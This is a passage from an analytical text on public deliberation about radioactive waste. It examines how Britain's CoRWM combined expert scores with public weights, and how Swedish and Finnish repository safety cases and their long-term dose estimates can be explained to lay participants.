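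An organiser could also announce beforehand who will turn participants' values into a recommendation and by what method, and later bring the same participants back to see whether they recognise their own reasoning in the result. Bringing them back looks feasible in CPRN's case, since 92 per cent of participants said they would come to another dialogue.

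## Combining expert scores with public values: the British committee of 2003–2006

In Canada, NWMO decided what the citizens' values implied for the choice of method. A British committee working at about the same time tried to do this in public. It asked specialists to score each option and asked lay people how much each consideration should count. Then it combined the results at public meetings.

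Ministers had lacked a policy for Britain's more dangerous radioactive waste since 1997, when they refused Nirex permission to build an underground laboratory. In November 2003 they set up the first Committee on Radioactive Waste Management (CoRWM), a later version of which still advises the government. The energy economist Gordon MacKerron chaired it, and it had places for twelve other members. Its final report, *Managing our radioactive waste safely* (2006), gives the committee's task as recommending an option that would protect people and the environment and also inspire public confidence. The waste, including what existing nuclear activities would still produce, came to about 478,000 cubic metres, five times the volume of the Royal Albert Hall.

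### From a long list to a shortlist

The committee had to start from a "blank sheet of paper". It listed fifteen options, including dumping the waste at sea, burying it in ice sheets and launching it into the sun. Some had been illegal or discredited for years, but starting with a repository would have given the public only one option, an approach Seaborn had criticised in Canada.

Members then applied pass-or-fail tests, such as whether an option would break a treaty or place an unacceptable burden on future generations. They proposed nine tests and added a tenth after the first public consultation, to exclude options that relied on other countries when Britain could manage the waste at home. They also commissioned 31 short technical studies, and reviewers criticised many of them. CoRWM quotes Faulkland Associates, the consultants who evaluated its work, as finding the studies fairly basic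 but in the end "adequate for their purpose".

Four options remained: long-term interim storage, geological disposal, phased geological disposal and shallow burial of some waste from dismantled reactors. In phased disposal, workers fill the repository but leave it open for up to about 300 years. All members agreed on every elimination except that of burial under the sea bed, where two dissented. They then split the four options into 14 variants, partly in response to the public. For example, many people wanted to avoid transporting waste, so the committee included stores at existing sites among the variants.

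The committee's decision to rule out "storage forever" deserved more argument. The committee reasoned that it would burden future generations and put health and security at risk. Those are good reasons, but the public was about to discuss how much to ask of future generations as one of the main value questions. People who wanted society to guard the waste permanently now had to argue for a store limited to 300 years.

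### Six ways of taking part

The committee looked at earlier British experience before designing its own programme. The obvious forerunner was the 1999 consensus conference organised by the UK Centre for Economic and Environmental Development. Its lay panel had concluded that the waste should go underground but remain monitored and retrievable. The committee also ran a trial of Deliberative Mapping, a method that Jacquelin Burgess, Andy Stirling and other researchers in London and Sussex had developed. In this method, citizens and specialists appraise the same options, and the organisers show where their judgments differ. The committee borrowed techniques from it but chose a procedure that ended in a single ranking.

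CoRWM describes six main strands of engagement between late 2004 and May 2006, besides open meetings, written consultations and a website.

| Strand | Participants | Main contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion groups | Eight groups of eight recruited citizens, each meeting twice for two hours | First reactions and concerns |
| Citizens' panels | Four panels of 12 to 16 recruited citizens, each meeting three times | Criteria, weights, preferences and comments on the draft |
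| Discussion guide | 568 groups that chose to take part | Most and least important criteria, and preferences |
| Schools project | 1,305 students aged 11 to 18 from 15 schools in Bedfordshire | Ranking of the criteria, and preferences |
| National stakeholder forum | 20 to 25 people from national bodies, meeting four times | Detailed weights and comments at every stage |
| Site round tables | Local organisations near 14 nuclear sites, meeting in eight places | Detailed weights and comments at every stage |

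The committee estimated that about 5,000 people took part, but most of them spent little time on the subject. A group using the discussion guide might spend an hour. The citizens' panels, which had the most time to learn, had at most 64 members in total. Recruiters sought a mix of ages, sexes and social classes, and excluded anyone who worked for the nuclear industry or belonged to an anti-nuclear group.

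The panels asked to meet specialists before they assessed anything, so each panel spent most of a day at its second meeting questioning four or five, whom the committee had picked for their range of views. Unlike the participants in CPRN's dialogue, panel members could hear where experts disagreed and question them about it.

### How the specialists scored the options

The committee mainly used multi-criteria decision analysis, which scores options on several criteria, weights the criteria and combines the results. Members drew up eleven headline criteria with help from the public and divided them into 27 narrower ones. "Security", for instance, covered theft, attack before the waste was in place and attack afterwards.

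CoRWM recruited about 70 specialists for seven workshops. In the summer of 2005 they agreed what each point on a scale from 1 to 9 would mean for each criterion. In December they scored the options for seven kinds of waste. A specialist typically had to defend a score to about ten others, with committee members and scientific observers present, and the group then tried to reach a consensus. The organisers recorded the reasons as well as the scores.

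A consensus score is easy to use, but it hides how much participants disagreed at first. It also depends on who attended. Environmental groups had few experts to send, and their absence was most noticeable in the safety workshop. CoRWM concedes that the specialists might have agreed less if attendance had been fuller.

The committee tried to fix this by publishing the scores and inviting comments. Several hundred people and organisations responded, though few proposed new numbers. The committee's analysts turned the objections into alternative scores and reran the calculation. This was much better than ignoring the dissenters, but it used their views only to test the original scores. A second full set of scores from scientists who doubted the case for disposal would have shown the disagreement more clearly.

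### How the weights work

The usual way to combine scores is a weighted sum. For an option *a* and *n* criteria:

V(a) = w₁s₁(a) + w₂s₂(a) + … + wₙsₙ(a)

Here s₁(a) is the option's score on the first criterion, w₁ is that criterion's weight, and the weights add up to 1. The option with the highest total ranks first.

The following example is invented. Suppose that specialists score a repository and a store on three criteria, where a high score is always good.

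| | Security | Sparing future generations a burden | Flexibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository's score | 7 | 8 | 3 |
| Store's score | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| Weights chosen by group A | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Weights chosen by group B | 40% | 20% | 40% |

With group A's weights, the repository gets 3.5 + 2.4 + 0.6 = 6.5 and the store gets 2.5 + 1.8 + 1.6 = 5.9. With group B's weights, the repository falls to 5.6 and the store rises to 6.4, so the ranking reverses even though nobody has changed their mind about the facts. The store wins whenever flexibility has more than about 29 per cent of the weight, however people divide the rest.

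Suppose a geologist in group A thinks the repository may leak, and cuts its score for sparing future generations from 8 to 6. Both options then total 5.9. A disagreement about the rock can therefore change the result as much as a disagreement about values. It helps to tell participants which kind of disagreement they are having, because evidence might settle the argument about the rock but not how much flexibility is worth.

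A criterion's weight depends on how much the options differ on it as well as on how important it is. Safety may matter more than anything else, but if every option is equally safe, it gives no reason to choose one over another. Committee members therefore used "swing weighting", asking for each criterion how big the difference was between the top and bottom of the scale and how much that difference mattered. They did this in public in March 2006, guided by the decision analyst Larry Phillips. CoRWM gives the result for high-level waste, the intensely radioactive residue from reprocessing used fuel.

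| Weight | Criteria |
|---|---|
| 23.3% each | Security; safety of the public during the first 300 years |
| 16.0% each | Flexibility; sparing future generations a burden |
| 7.7% | Safety of workers |
| 7.1% | Effects on the environment |
| 4.0% | Ease of implementation |
| 1.7% | Local amenity |
| 0.9% | Social and economic effects |

The members set these weights themselves. They had the public's views available and used the most extreme of them to decide how far to vary the weights in later tests. They had said from the start that they would make their own judgments rather than pass on other people's. That is defensible for an advisory committee, but no citizens' panel set the baseline weights.

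Participants in the public strands had also answered different questions. The citizens' panels and the stakeholder meetings considered the gap between the best and worst options on each criterion, which is close to what swing weighting needs. Groups using the discussion guide named their four most important criteria and two least important, and the students ranked the list. The public rated the environment among the most important issues, yet it received only 7.1 per cent of the weight. The options may have differed little in their environmental effects, so the low weight does not necessarily mean that the committee overrode anyone. Still, a participant who had put the environment first would need this explained.

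The students and the discussion-guide groups gave less importance to flexibility and to the burden on future generations than the panels did. CoRWM suggests that they had less chance to deliberate, and that the difference may show the value of deliberation. That may be right, but the groups had also answered a different question, so the comparison cannot show how much deliberation contributed.

### What the calculation showed

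For high-level waste, phased disposal scored highest, with ordinary geological disposal close behind and every form of storage further behind. Storage still scored lower than disposal when the weight on future burdens was halved. According to CoRWM, storage would have overtaken geological disposal only if flexibility had carried about 35 per cent of the total weight, more than twice its actual share. The result for uranium, which is less hazardous and might serve as fuel, was much less secure, and small changes in the weights could have put a central underground store first.

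The most demanding test represented the views of environmental groups. Analysts raised the weight on the environment from 7.1 to 15.6 per cent and greatly increased the weights on amenity and ease of implementation. They also lowered the disposal options' scores on future burdens to match those for storage, in case a repository performed badly. Geological disposal still came first, but only just ahead of underground stores at existing sites, and phased disposal fell below some of the stores.

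CoRWM describes this test as also placing much more weight on flexibility. That is true relative to safety, but flexibility's share of the total fell from 16.0 to 15.6 per cent because the weights have to add up to 100. The test was severe in most respects, but it came nowhere near the 35 per cent at which flexibility alone would have changed the answer. Readers could see this only because the committee had published the weights.

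More seriously, the model left out public safety beyond 300 years. The committee had to compare stores and repositories over the same period, and it doubted that regulators would accept a promise to look after stores for longer than that. Specialists scored the long-term safety of disposal separately and expressed high or very high confidence in it, but the total did not include those scores. The ranking therefore excluded almost all of the period that makes the waste an unusual problem.

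Long-term safety still affected the total indirectly. Disposal scored well on sparing future generations a burden, but it spares them only if the repository works. At least one member objected that a leak would also be a burden, and that better stores and institutions could make storage less of one. The ranking therefore depended partly on a belief about the far future that was not tested in the weighted sum.

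Dietz and Morton (2011), in *Strategic appraisal of environmental risks*, compared the committee's work with the Stern Review, a British government study of the economics of climate change. They judged both fit for purpose, but thought the committee would have handled uncertainty better if it had used explicit probabilities, as Stern did. Morton had been on the consulting team that ran the committee's analysis. Probabilities would have let a specialist give one score for a repository that works and another for one that leaks, instead of a single score for both. But the committee would still have needed an estimate of how likely a leak was, which experts often dispute under deep uncertainty.

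### Why the committee made a second judgment

The committee also assessed each option as a whole rather than criterion by criterion. This followed a model by Ortwin Renn, a German sociologist who advised on the design. The members wanted to consider questions that the scoring could not handle, especially safety after 300 years. Judging whole options also lets people say that a calculation has produced the wrong answer and then work out why.

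Over several months, members discussed long-term safety, ethics and how long stores and institutions last. In April 2006, at a public meeting in Edinburgh, they showed their provisional preferences for each kind of waste and questioned one another about their reasons. A large majority favoured some form of geological disposal for high-level waste, used fuel and plutonium. CoRWM notes that this was consistent with the calculation. But the same people had set the weights two weeks earlier and knew how the options had ranked, so their agreement with the calculation is weaker confirmation than a separate group's would have been.

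The discussion uncovered a problem with the public's answers, because they could be read as majority support for either retrievable waste or disposal. Phased disposal had been popular because it seemed to offer both early action and the chance to change course. Counting its supporters with those who preferred storage gave 61, 61 and 58 per cent in favour of retrievable waste in the three main citizen exercises. Counting them with those who preferred other kinds of disposal gave 60, 63 and 97 per cent in favour of disposal. One member favoured the first reading, and several others favoured the second.

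Both readings of the votes were fair, because the people who chose phased disposal counted in each majority. The committee raised the matter again in the final round of engagement and reported that citizens "appeared to confirm" that they wanted disposal. As in CPRN's dialogue, it would have been more useful to make people choose between the two early on.

Members unanimously preferred to close a repository early, which in practice meant at least a century in the future. They thought keeping it accessible for a few more centuries would add little knowledge and a lot of work. But they could not agree to recommend early closure when so many participants wanted phased disposal. Some members thought a host community should have considerable influence over the decision, while others thought leaving a repository open for 300 years should not be an option. The committee published the disagreement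 and left the question for later debate.

### The dispute over scientific expertise

By the time of the Edinburgh meeting, the committee had spent more than a year answering the charge that it neglected science. In December 2004 the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Radioactive Waste Management* examined its role. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the peers expressed "astonishment" that the waste committee had been required to begin with a blank sheet, and said they had "no confidence" in its members' technical ability to understand the science. They also complained that Howard Dalton, chief scientist at the sponsoring department, was not involved.

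The criticism soon divided the committee itself. Keith Baverstock, a radiation scientist, was suspended from January 2005, and David Ball, a risk management specialist, stepped back at about the same time. Baverstock then lost his place, which a comment piece, Resilience's *UK* (2005), called a "sacking", and Ball resigned. As former members, Baverstock and Ball (2005) attacked the committee's "wayward approach" in *The UK Committee on Radioactive Waste Management*. Nuclear Engineering International reported that MacKerron declined to comment on Baverstock.

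Ball (2006), in *Deliberating Over Britain's Nuclear Waste*, argued that the committee had consciously failed to adopt a science strategy until outsiders pressed it to, and had made poor use of other expertise, including social science. He suspected a "relativist tendency" among members who regarded science as discredited. He thought the episode showed that combining analysis with public deliberation takes special expertise to do well, and he did not blame the combination itself.

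Much of what Baverstock and Ball said about timing was true, although they had left after a bitter quarrel and were hardly neutral. CoRWM accepts that at first it concentrated on public engagement and did not fully set out the role of science. In its defence, it says that ministers deliberately appointed a broad committee to oversee the work and bring in experts when needed. It could point to the 70 specialists, to a panel that Dalton set up, and to the Lords committee's later remark that it was encouraged by the new emphasis on science.

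In *The long-term management of radioactive waste* (2006), the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, took a more constructive line. It urged the committee to engage better with scientists and wanted the committee's successor to have much stronger scientific capacity, but it did not want to return to decisions by experts alone. It wrote that a body like CoRWM should find out citizens' values and priorities and "marry these with technical and scientific issues".

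The two sides agreed on more than their quarrel suggested, and the committee eventually recommended what most scientists in the field already favoured. A critic could fairly say that it had spent two and a half years reaching a familiar answer. Its supporters could just as fairly reply that experts had given that answer for decades without persuading the public, and that the committee's job was to find out whether people who had seen the alternatives would accept it. The committee could have avoided much of the trouble by recruiting its scientific panels at the same time as its citizens' panels, which would have cost little.

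Outside assessments of the finished process were fairly favourable. Faulkland Associates judged the decision analysis valid despite its "inherent limitations". Peter Simmons and Karen Bickerstaff, academics who studied the programme, called the public engagement the most elaborate and extensive yet for this kind of issue. Morton, Airoldi and Phillips (2009), who had worked on the analysis, described the recommendations as "remarkably well-received" in *Nuclear risk management on stage*.

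The committee was less open about one of its checks. It invited senior scientists and engineers to review how it had used science, and CoRWM reports that they concluded the work appeared fit for purpose. It published only a short summary of the meeting and kept the full note private. Anonymity may have made the reviewers more candid, but outsiders could not see what reservations they had expressed on the point critics had raised.

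### The recommendation and its qualifications

The committee delivered fifteen recommendations in July 2006 and asked ministers to treat them as a package. "Within the present state of knowledge", it considered geological disposal the best available approach compared with the risks of other methods. Secure interim storage had to continue for as long as necessary, in case the repository opened late or never opened. The committee wanted new stores designed to last at least 100 years, more research, regular opportunities to reconsider, and freedom to adopt a better method if one emerged. Communities would have to volunteer, could withdraw up to a point agreed beforehand, and should end up better off.

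The warning about public consent became weaker and then less prominent between drafts. At a private meeting in April, one member put forward a "rough strategy", which said that social and ethical concerns were sufficient to prevent a consensus in favour of disposal at that time. The draft that the committee published later that month said such concerns "might mean" that there was not enough agreement to go ahead. The final version moved this warning from the numbered recommendations to the explanation beneath one of them, and added the aim of disposal "as soon as practicable". The public's generally favourable response to the draft gave some reason for more confidence. But anyone who read only the numbered list would miss how doubtful the committee had been about public consent.

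The full report is much more candid about uncertainty. It sets out the arguments for and against confidence in disposal and concludes that neither side can prove its case. One member endorsed the package but recorded a "fundamental concern" that nobody had sufficiently demonstrated long-term safety. The committee also tested a claim by the Low Level Radiation Campaign, a pressure group, that official methods underestimate the harm from some kinds of exposure. The group's original figures would have roughly doubled the worst-case risk. Its later figures for uranium would have multiplied the risk by about 25, but the group had not published the basis for them. Most committee members were unconvinced, though one thought the claim credible enough to justify waiting.

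This is a good way to report a minority scientific view. Readers learn what difference it would make if it were right, why most members rejected it, and that one member did not. But most people never read that far into a report of nearly 200 pages, and the short versions left out much of this detail. The government's web page for *Managing our Radioactive Waste Safely* (2006) summarises the main finding as "Geological disposal is the best available long term solution". This omits the reference to present knowledge and the comparison with other risks, and changes an "approach" into a "solution". Opponents simplified the finding too. On Greenpeace's website, bex (2006) called geological disposal "deep dumping" in *Bury it deep under the carpet*.

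The government's first response, in October 2006, was more careful. IEMA (2006) reported that ministers accepted disposal for old waste and waste from existing nuclear activities, and that they accepted the need for interim storage. The committee had also asked for an independent body to oversee the work, but the UK Government response included draft terms for a reconstituted CoRWM, under the heading of a future advisory committee.

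The limits of the recommendation mattered most when the government turned to new reactors. CoRWM had insisted that its conclusions did not give "a red or green light" to building them. Its members agreed unanimously that nobody could use the public's views to endorse disposal of the extra waste, because choosing to create waste raises different ethical questions from dealing with existing waste. By 2008 the government wanted to explore putting existing and new waste in the same repository. Andrew Blowers, a social scientist, and other former committee members protested that ministers were using a conclusion about unavoidable waste to justify making more.

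## Explaining risks that last a hundred thousand years

Although CoRWM's specialists had expressed high confidence in public safety after 300 years, CoRWM left it out of its weighted sum. A safety case sets out the basis for such confidence. It presents the structured argument and evidence that a repository will be safe, and states what remains uncertain. Nobody can test a prediction about conditions 100,000 years from now, but people can examine each step that leads to it, asking what the engineers assumed and how much the prediction would change if those assumptions were wrong.

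### From a broken canister to a dose

The most certain step is working out how much of the waste remains. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,100 years, so 100,000 years is about 4.15 half-lives. The share left is:

(1/2)^(100,000 ÷ 24,100) = (1/2)^4.15 ≈ 0.056, or roughly 6 per cent

Radioactive decay does not depend on climate, politics or groundwater, so physicists can predict it with great confidence. The rate of decay gives little idea of the danger, though, because a substance has to reach people before it can harm them. Plutonium dissolves poorly and sticks to clay. SKB's *Post-closure safety for the final repository for spent nuclear fuel at Forsmark* (2022) includes a case in which one canister breaks after 100,000 years. In that case, plutonium-239 contributes well under 1 per cent of the peak dose. Most of the dose comes from nickel-59 and from radium-226, which keeps forming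 as uranium in the fuel decays. A chart of plutonium decay would therefore lead lay participants to worry about the wrong substance.

Engineers then ask how the barriers could fail. At Forsmark, SKB plans to surround each of about 6,000 copper canisters with a buffer of clay. Over a period of a million years, it could not rule out two kinds of canister failure. In the corrosion scenario, groundwater erodes the clay around a few canisters and then corrodes the copper until the canisters fail. In the earthquake scenario, a large earthquake shifts the rock along a fracture that crosses a canister. *SSM's Evaluation of the Long-Term Safety of the Proposed Repository* (Strömberg and Dverstorp, 2014) describes a third possibility that the Swedish regulator also examined, the collapse of a canister under pressure. SKB believes it can rule out collapse, but it calculated the consequences to show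 how much protection the other barriers give.

For each scenario, SKB calculates how fast the exposed fuel would dissolve, how much radioactive material the clay and rock would hold back, and how much people might take in from water and food. It repeats the calculation many times with different input values (6,916 times for earthquakes) and averages the results. Where SKB knows too little about a process that might help, it often assumes that it doesn't. For example, nobody can say what a fracture would be like after an earthquake, so SKB assumes the rock would not slow the release.

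The result is a yearly dose in sieverts, a unit that reflects the harm radiation may do to the body. A microsievert is a millionth of a sievert. SKB then compares the dose with a legal limit, which Sweden sets as a risk. The yearly risk of harm to a representative person in the most exposed group must not exceed one in a million, where harm means cancer, fatal or not, and hereditary damage. To convert dose into risk, the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *Regulations and General Advice Concerning the Protection of Human Health* (2009) gives a factor of 7.3 per cent per sievert. Dividing the limit by this factor gives the dose:

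0.000001 ÷ 0.073 ≈ 0.0000137 sieverts, or about 14 microsieverts a year

The factor is an estimate by the International Commission on Radiological Protection that assumes harm is proportional to dose even at very low doses. The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *Punkt 30 Strålskyddsreglering* (2017), prepared for the court that examined SKB's application, describes this as a scientifically grounded and cautious starting point. It adds that the commission has since adjusted its factors slightly. The newer figure of about 5.7 per cent would raise the permitted dose to about 18 microsieverts.

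The table gives SKB's main results, with the same factor used to turn each dose into a risk.

| Case | Peak yearly dose (microsieverts) | Yearly risk of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Corrosion, main calculation | 0.17 | 1 in 81 million |
| Earthquake, at any time from 1,000 to a million years | 0.18 | 1 in 76 million |
| One canister assumed to break in an earthquake after 100,000 years | 5.7 | 1 in 2.4 million |
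| *Swedish limit* | *14* | *1 in a million* |
| All canisters assumed to have failed at the start | 32.8 | 1 in 420,000 |
| The same, with nothing inside any canister slowing the release | 216 | 1 in 63,000 |
| *Typical natural background radiation* | *1,000* | *1 in 14,000* |

The 0.18 microsieverts for earthquakes is an average that accounts for how unlikely the damage is. SKB estimates about an 8 per cent chance that an earthquake will break at least one canister within a million years, so most likely nobody will receive a dose from earthquake damage. If a canister did break, people living nearby afterwards could receive many times the average.

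The cases in which every canister has already failed are probably the most useful for a lay panel. They show what would happen if SKB is wrong about the canisters, without anyone having to agree on how likely that is. With all 6,000 failed, the dose would peak at a little over twice the limit. By simple proportion, about 2,600 could fail at the start before the dose reached the limit. In the worst variant, the dose would peak after about 2,500 years at roughly a fifth of natural background. That variant still assumes that the clay stays intact, so it doesn't cover everything failing at once. In a separate case, with all the clay gone after 20,000 years, the dose peaked at 66 microsieverts.

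SKB also reproduced its main results with a much simpler set of equations, and regards the agreement as grounds for more confidence. The agreement makes a programming error less likely, but both calculations used the same data and would share any mistake in it. Outside review can catch more errors. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *The Post-closure Radiological Safety Case for a Spent Fuel Repository in Sweden* (2012), a review by international experts, found an earlier version of the analysis sufficient and credible for the licensing decision at hand.

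Finland uses almost the same repository design but a different test. For the first several thousand years, while the environment is reasonably predictable, the yearly dose to the most exposed people must stay below 100 microsieverts. After that, the rules limit how much radioactive material may enter the environment, which avoids guessing how people will live. An assessment of the Finnish site, published by SKB, uses both measures.

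The Swedish limit takes account of how likely a dose is, whereas the Finnish one applies to the dose people would receive if the repository develops as expected. Finland is therefore not necessarily seven times laxer than Sweden. Sweden also accepts ten times the usual risk, equivalent to about 140 microsieverts, if only a few people are exposed, such as a household with its own well.

Posiva concluded in its 2010 interim summary that releases from any canisters that failed would have negligible consequences. STUK accepted that Posiva had shown enough for a construction licence, but wanted clearer safety arguments and less uncertainty about the barriers. STUK and its outside experts have spent more than 250 person-years on the project since 2000, according to Xinhua. In August 2026 STUK found that Posiva met the requirements for operating, according to World Nuclear News' *Finnish regulator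 gives positive decision on used fuel repository*. It still proposed that Posiva update the long-term safety case once the disposal system is running, so a favourable decision can leave questions open.

### One number, a range or a comparison

A single number is easy to remember and compare with a limit. Listeners who hear "The dose is 0.17 microsieverts and the limit is 14" can tell that SKB expects to meet the standard with plenty to spare. But because the figure is precise, they may think the model behind it is certain. As with the one-in-a-million leak in the Seaborn example, a small chance that the model is badly wrong could matter more than the calculated dose.

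Comparing 0.17 with 14 is the neatest way to present the safety case, but it has a further problem. The doses in SKB's main scenarios normally peak at about a million years, and the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority advises that a strict comparison with the limit is "not meaningful" beyond 100,000 years.

Giving the public a number for the risk is better than assuring them that there will be no harm. SKB says in its brochure *Final repository for spent nuclear fuel* that it disposes of the fuel so that it causes no harm "now or in the future". The doses SKB calculates are tiny but not zero, and the regulator assumes that any dose carries some risk. People who read the brochure and later find the table of doses may reasonably feel misled, even if the repository is as good as SKB believes.

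A range shows that the answer depends on choices made by the modellers. SKB's main corrosion figure is 0.17 microsieverts, but two other ways of describing the fractures in the rock give 0.6 and 0.82. If water also flows past the canisters from the start, the highest figure is 1.1. These results are reassuring because all are less than a tenth of the limit. But the range covers only the cases SKB tried. Some scientists in Sweden dispute the chemistry of copper corrosion, and they may think the true figure lies outside the range.

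Comparing doses with background radiation gives people a sense of scale. A person in Sweden receives about 0.17 microsieverts from natural sources in ninety minutes, and reaches the limit in about five days. Posiva's *Safety case for the disposal of spent nuclear fuel at Olkiluoto* (2012) makes a similar comparison and finds radiation from the repository mostly far below natural background.

The comparison can also suggest that a dose is acceptable because nature delivers a larger one. By the same arithmetic, natural background carries a yearly risk of about one in 14,000, and a repository would add to that risk. People can refuse a repository but not background radiation. Sandman's point about outrage applies here, since comparing the size of doses doesn't address consent.

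### Pictures of time

The Swedish regulator divides the future into periods according to how much a calculation can establish.

| Time after closure | What the regulator expects |
|---|---|
| Up to about 1,000 years | A detailed analysis, credible on many points, including climate and surroundings |
| Up to about 100,000 years, or one ice-age cycle | A quantitative risk analysis, supported by other evidence |
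| Up to a million years at most | A simplified calculation, judged together with other signs of how well the barriers work |

Dividing time like this shows lay participants that scientists are less confident about later periods but still know something about them. However, the boundaries look more definite than they are. The regulator calls them approximate, and nothing in the rock changes at the 100,000-year mark. Participants may also hear that the risk analysis becomes less exact and conclude that the danger has passed.

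Predictions also become unreliable sooner for some subjects than for others. Physicists know what share of plutonium will remain in 100,000 years far better than anyone knows where Swedes will get their drinking water in 300 years. *The Crucial Role of Nomothetic and Idiographic Conceptions of Time* (Moser, Stauffacher and colleagues, 2012) discusses a related difficulty among experts. Those in some disciplines think of time in terms of general laws, and those in others think of it in terms of particular events, so colleagues on the same waste project may misunderstand one another. An organiser could draw separate timelines for radioactive decay, rock, ice and human society, each fading out where prediction becomes guesswork.

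Frenay and Parotte (2022) found four ideas of time among Belgian stakeholders, who were often unaware of holding them. Each idea significantly affected which way of managing nuclear waste a stakeholder would consider.

The shape of a diagram can affect how people judge the risk of nuclear waste. In *The influence of linear and cyclical temporal representations on risk perception*, Moser, Stauffacher and colleagues (2012) showed some participants a graphic that presented time as a line, others a graphic that presented it as a cycle, and a control group neither. Both graphics lowered the perceived risk compared with the control group. The effect differed between people with stable beliefs about nuclear waste and people who were still ambivalent. Women perceived more risk than men, as in many earlier studies.

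Participants who saw a picture of time were less concerned than those who did not, even though the picture does not make a repository safer. This suggests that a timeline is not a neutral aid. Perhaps any diagram makes an enormous period look orderly, or perhaps it corrects an exaggerated fear, which would be an improvement. The experiment measured perceived risk rather than understanding, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations. Before using a timeline, an organiser should test whether people who have seen it answer factual questions better than people who have not.

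Both pictures had the same kind of effect, so the experiment gives little reason to prefer one, and technical accuracy is a better guide. A line suits radioactive decay, which goes in one direction, and a cycle suits ice ages. The Swedish regulator allows SKB to describe the climate after 100,000 years as a series of identical ice-age cycles, though real ones would differ.

Pictures of the future may also influence people's expectations of how competent their descendants will be. *From risk to vulnerability* (2015), an online experiment with 300 people, treated society's perceived ability to adapt as separate from perceived risk. Two participants could agree about the chance of a leak and still disagree about the repository, because only one expected later generations to cope with a leak.

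### Old uranium, buried copper and future wells

A natural analogue is a natural or archaeological object whose long history shows how a repository material or process may behave. At Cigar Lake in northern Saskatchewan, clay surrounds a rich uranium deposit more than 400 metres underground. The ore is over a billion years old, yet there is almost no trace of it at the surface. At Oklo in Gabon, nuclear chain reactions started naturally in uranium ore about two billion years ago, and most of the plutonium they produced stayed close to where it formed. The evidence for copper is archaeological and covers a shorter period. A bronze cannon from the Swedish warship *Kronan*, which sank in 1676, had corroded very little after three centuries buried in clay on the seabed.

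These examples give people something they can picture, and they cover longer periods than any laboratory experiment can. They are persuasive partly because they don't come from a model. Posiva uses such analogues as evidence that is hard to quantify but strengthens confidence in the calculations.

However, people can study only the deposits that survived. If groundwater had carried away 990 of 1,000 uranium deposits, the remaining ten would look just as reassuring as if all 1,000 had survived. The analogues also differ from a repository. Neither Cigar Lake nor Oklo contains a copper canister. The cannon has lasted only three centuries and has not been through an ice age. Analogues show that clay and rock can contain these materials for an extremely long time, but not how often this happens or whether it will happen at Forsmark. Organisers who present Cigar Lake should therefore also ask a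 geologist to describe a deposit that leaked.

Dose figures describe nobody in particular, and stories about future people make up for that. In one scenario, people in the year 3000 have forgotten about a repository and drill a well into it. For its existing repository for low- and intermediate-level waste at Forsmark, SKB calculated that this would give a yearly dose of 1.3 millisieverts (1,300 microsieverts), somewhat more than typical natural background. Using the Swedish factor for converting dose to risk, the yearly risk is about one in 10,500. The figure does not apply to used fuel, because the existing repository is much shallower than the planned one and holds different waste.

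A good story helps participants see that records may disappear and that the people harmed may have had no say. But each added detail makes a story more vivid and less likely. A farming family drilling a well in the year 3000 is less probable than somebody drilling a well at some time, though it may feel more probable. The storyteller also decides who appears in the story. SKB must report how intrusion would affect people near the repository, but the Swedish regulator does not require it to report the direct consequences for the intruders. The official story can therefore omit the driller who brings up a piece of fuel, probably the first person a reader would think of.

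### Saying what nobody can predict

An organiser can list what the forecast leaves out instead of trying to improve it. Nobody knows what language people at Forsmark will speak in 10,000 years, whether they will understand radiation, or when a large earthquake will occur. Statements like these are honest and easy to follow, but on their own they can lead participants to conclude that the experts know nothing about the far future and that the calculations are worthless.

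Participants can judge an unknown better if they hear how engineers dealt with it and how much it affects the dose. SKB does not know what a fracture will be like after an earthquake, so it assumes that the rock will retain no radioactive material, and it still calculates an average dose of only 0.18 microsieverts. Because people may forget the site, SKB designs a repository that needs no caretakers. Participants should also hear about the unknowns that have no such remedy.

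In *Communication on the Safety Case for a Deep Geological Repository* (2017), the Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body within the OECD, drew lessons from successful and failed attempts to explain technical results to non-technical audiences. It saw benefits in training technical experts to communicate and in involving communication specialists from the beginning, rather than asking them to simplify a finished document. This makes sense because a specialist who joins at the end cannot ask for the calculation the public most wants to see. The guidance is based on agencies' experience rather than controlled comparisons, and many of those agencies wanted a repository to go ahead.

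SKB had recognised the need much earlier. The foreword to *Spent nuclear fuel* (Hedin, 1997) acknowledges that the public needed a better explanation of how radioactive material harms people, and complains that interest groups tend to present only one side. The complaint is fair, but SKB's own "now or in the future" brochure is also one-sided.

The anthropologist Vincent Ialenti did fieldwork in Finland between 2012 and 2014 among the experts who produced Posiva's safety case, and described it in *Deep Time Reckoning* (2020). The experts often reasoned by analogy, for example by studying the Greenland ice sheet to learn what ice might do to Finland. They worked in a long chain, each team using the previous team's results, so no single person had mastered the whole. They regarded their scenarios as tools for testing a repository rather than as prophecies.

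Ialenti also found that the work depended on particular people. A senior expert, whom he calls Seppo, still influenced colleagues years after his death, and some of what Seppo knew had never been fully written down. A project designed to last 100,000 years could therefore lose knowledge within one working lifetime when someone died.

A lay panel that hears from only one confident spokesperson gets a false picture of this work. It would learn more from two or three specialists who explain what they receive from colleagues, what they must take on trust, and what worries them. Ialenti hopes the wider public can learn to think about deep time through exercises like those the experts use. He may be right, but he studied experts, so his fieldwork cannot show that the exercises would help lay people.

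Whichever presentations an organiser uses, the simplest way to check understanding is to ask participants to explain the result in their own words and listen for common mistakes.

| Presentation | Participants have misread it if they conclude that |
|---|---|
| Single number | everyone near the site will receive that dose |
| Range | the true answer cannot lie outside it |
| Comparison with background | a dose smaller than nature's must be harmless |
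| Time in periods | the danger ends when the detailed analysis does |
| Natural analogue | nature has already proved that the design works |
| Story about future people | this is the most likely way for the repository to fail |
| Plain statement of ignorance | all predictions about the far future are equally weak |

### Value judgments inside the calculation

The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette made a more basic objection in *Burying Uncertainty* (1993), a book mainly about the repository proposed at Yucca Mountain, Nevada. Nobody can wait thousands of years to see whether a model was right, so assessors have to decide which simplifications are acceptable and how much evidence is enough. She argued that these decisions are partly ethical because they determine who suffers from a mistake. Rejecting a safe site costs the developer money, while accepting an unsafe one harms the public.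 She also accused assessors of arguing from ignorance when they treated a lack of evidence that a site would fail as evidence that it was safe. She concluded that governments should protect the public against the worse mistake, and she preferred to store the waste for about a century where it could be monitored and retrieved.

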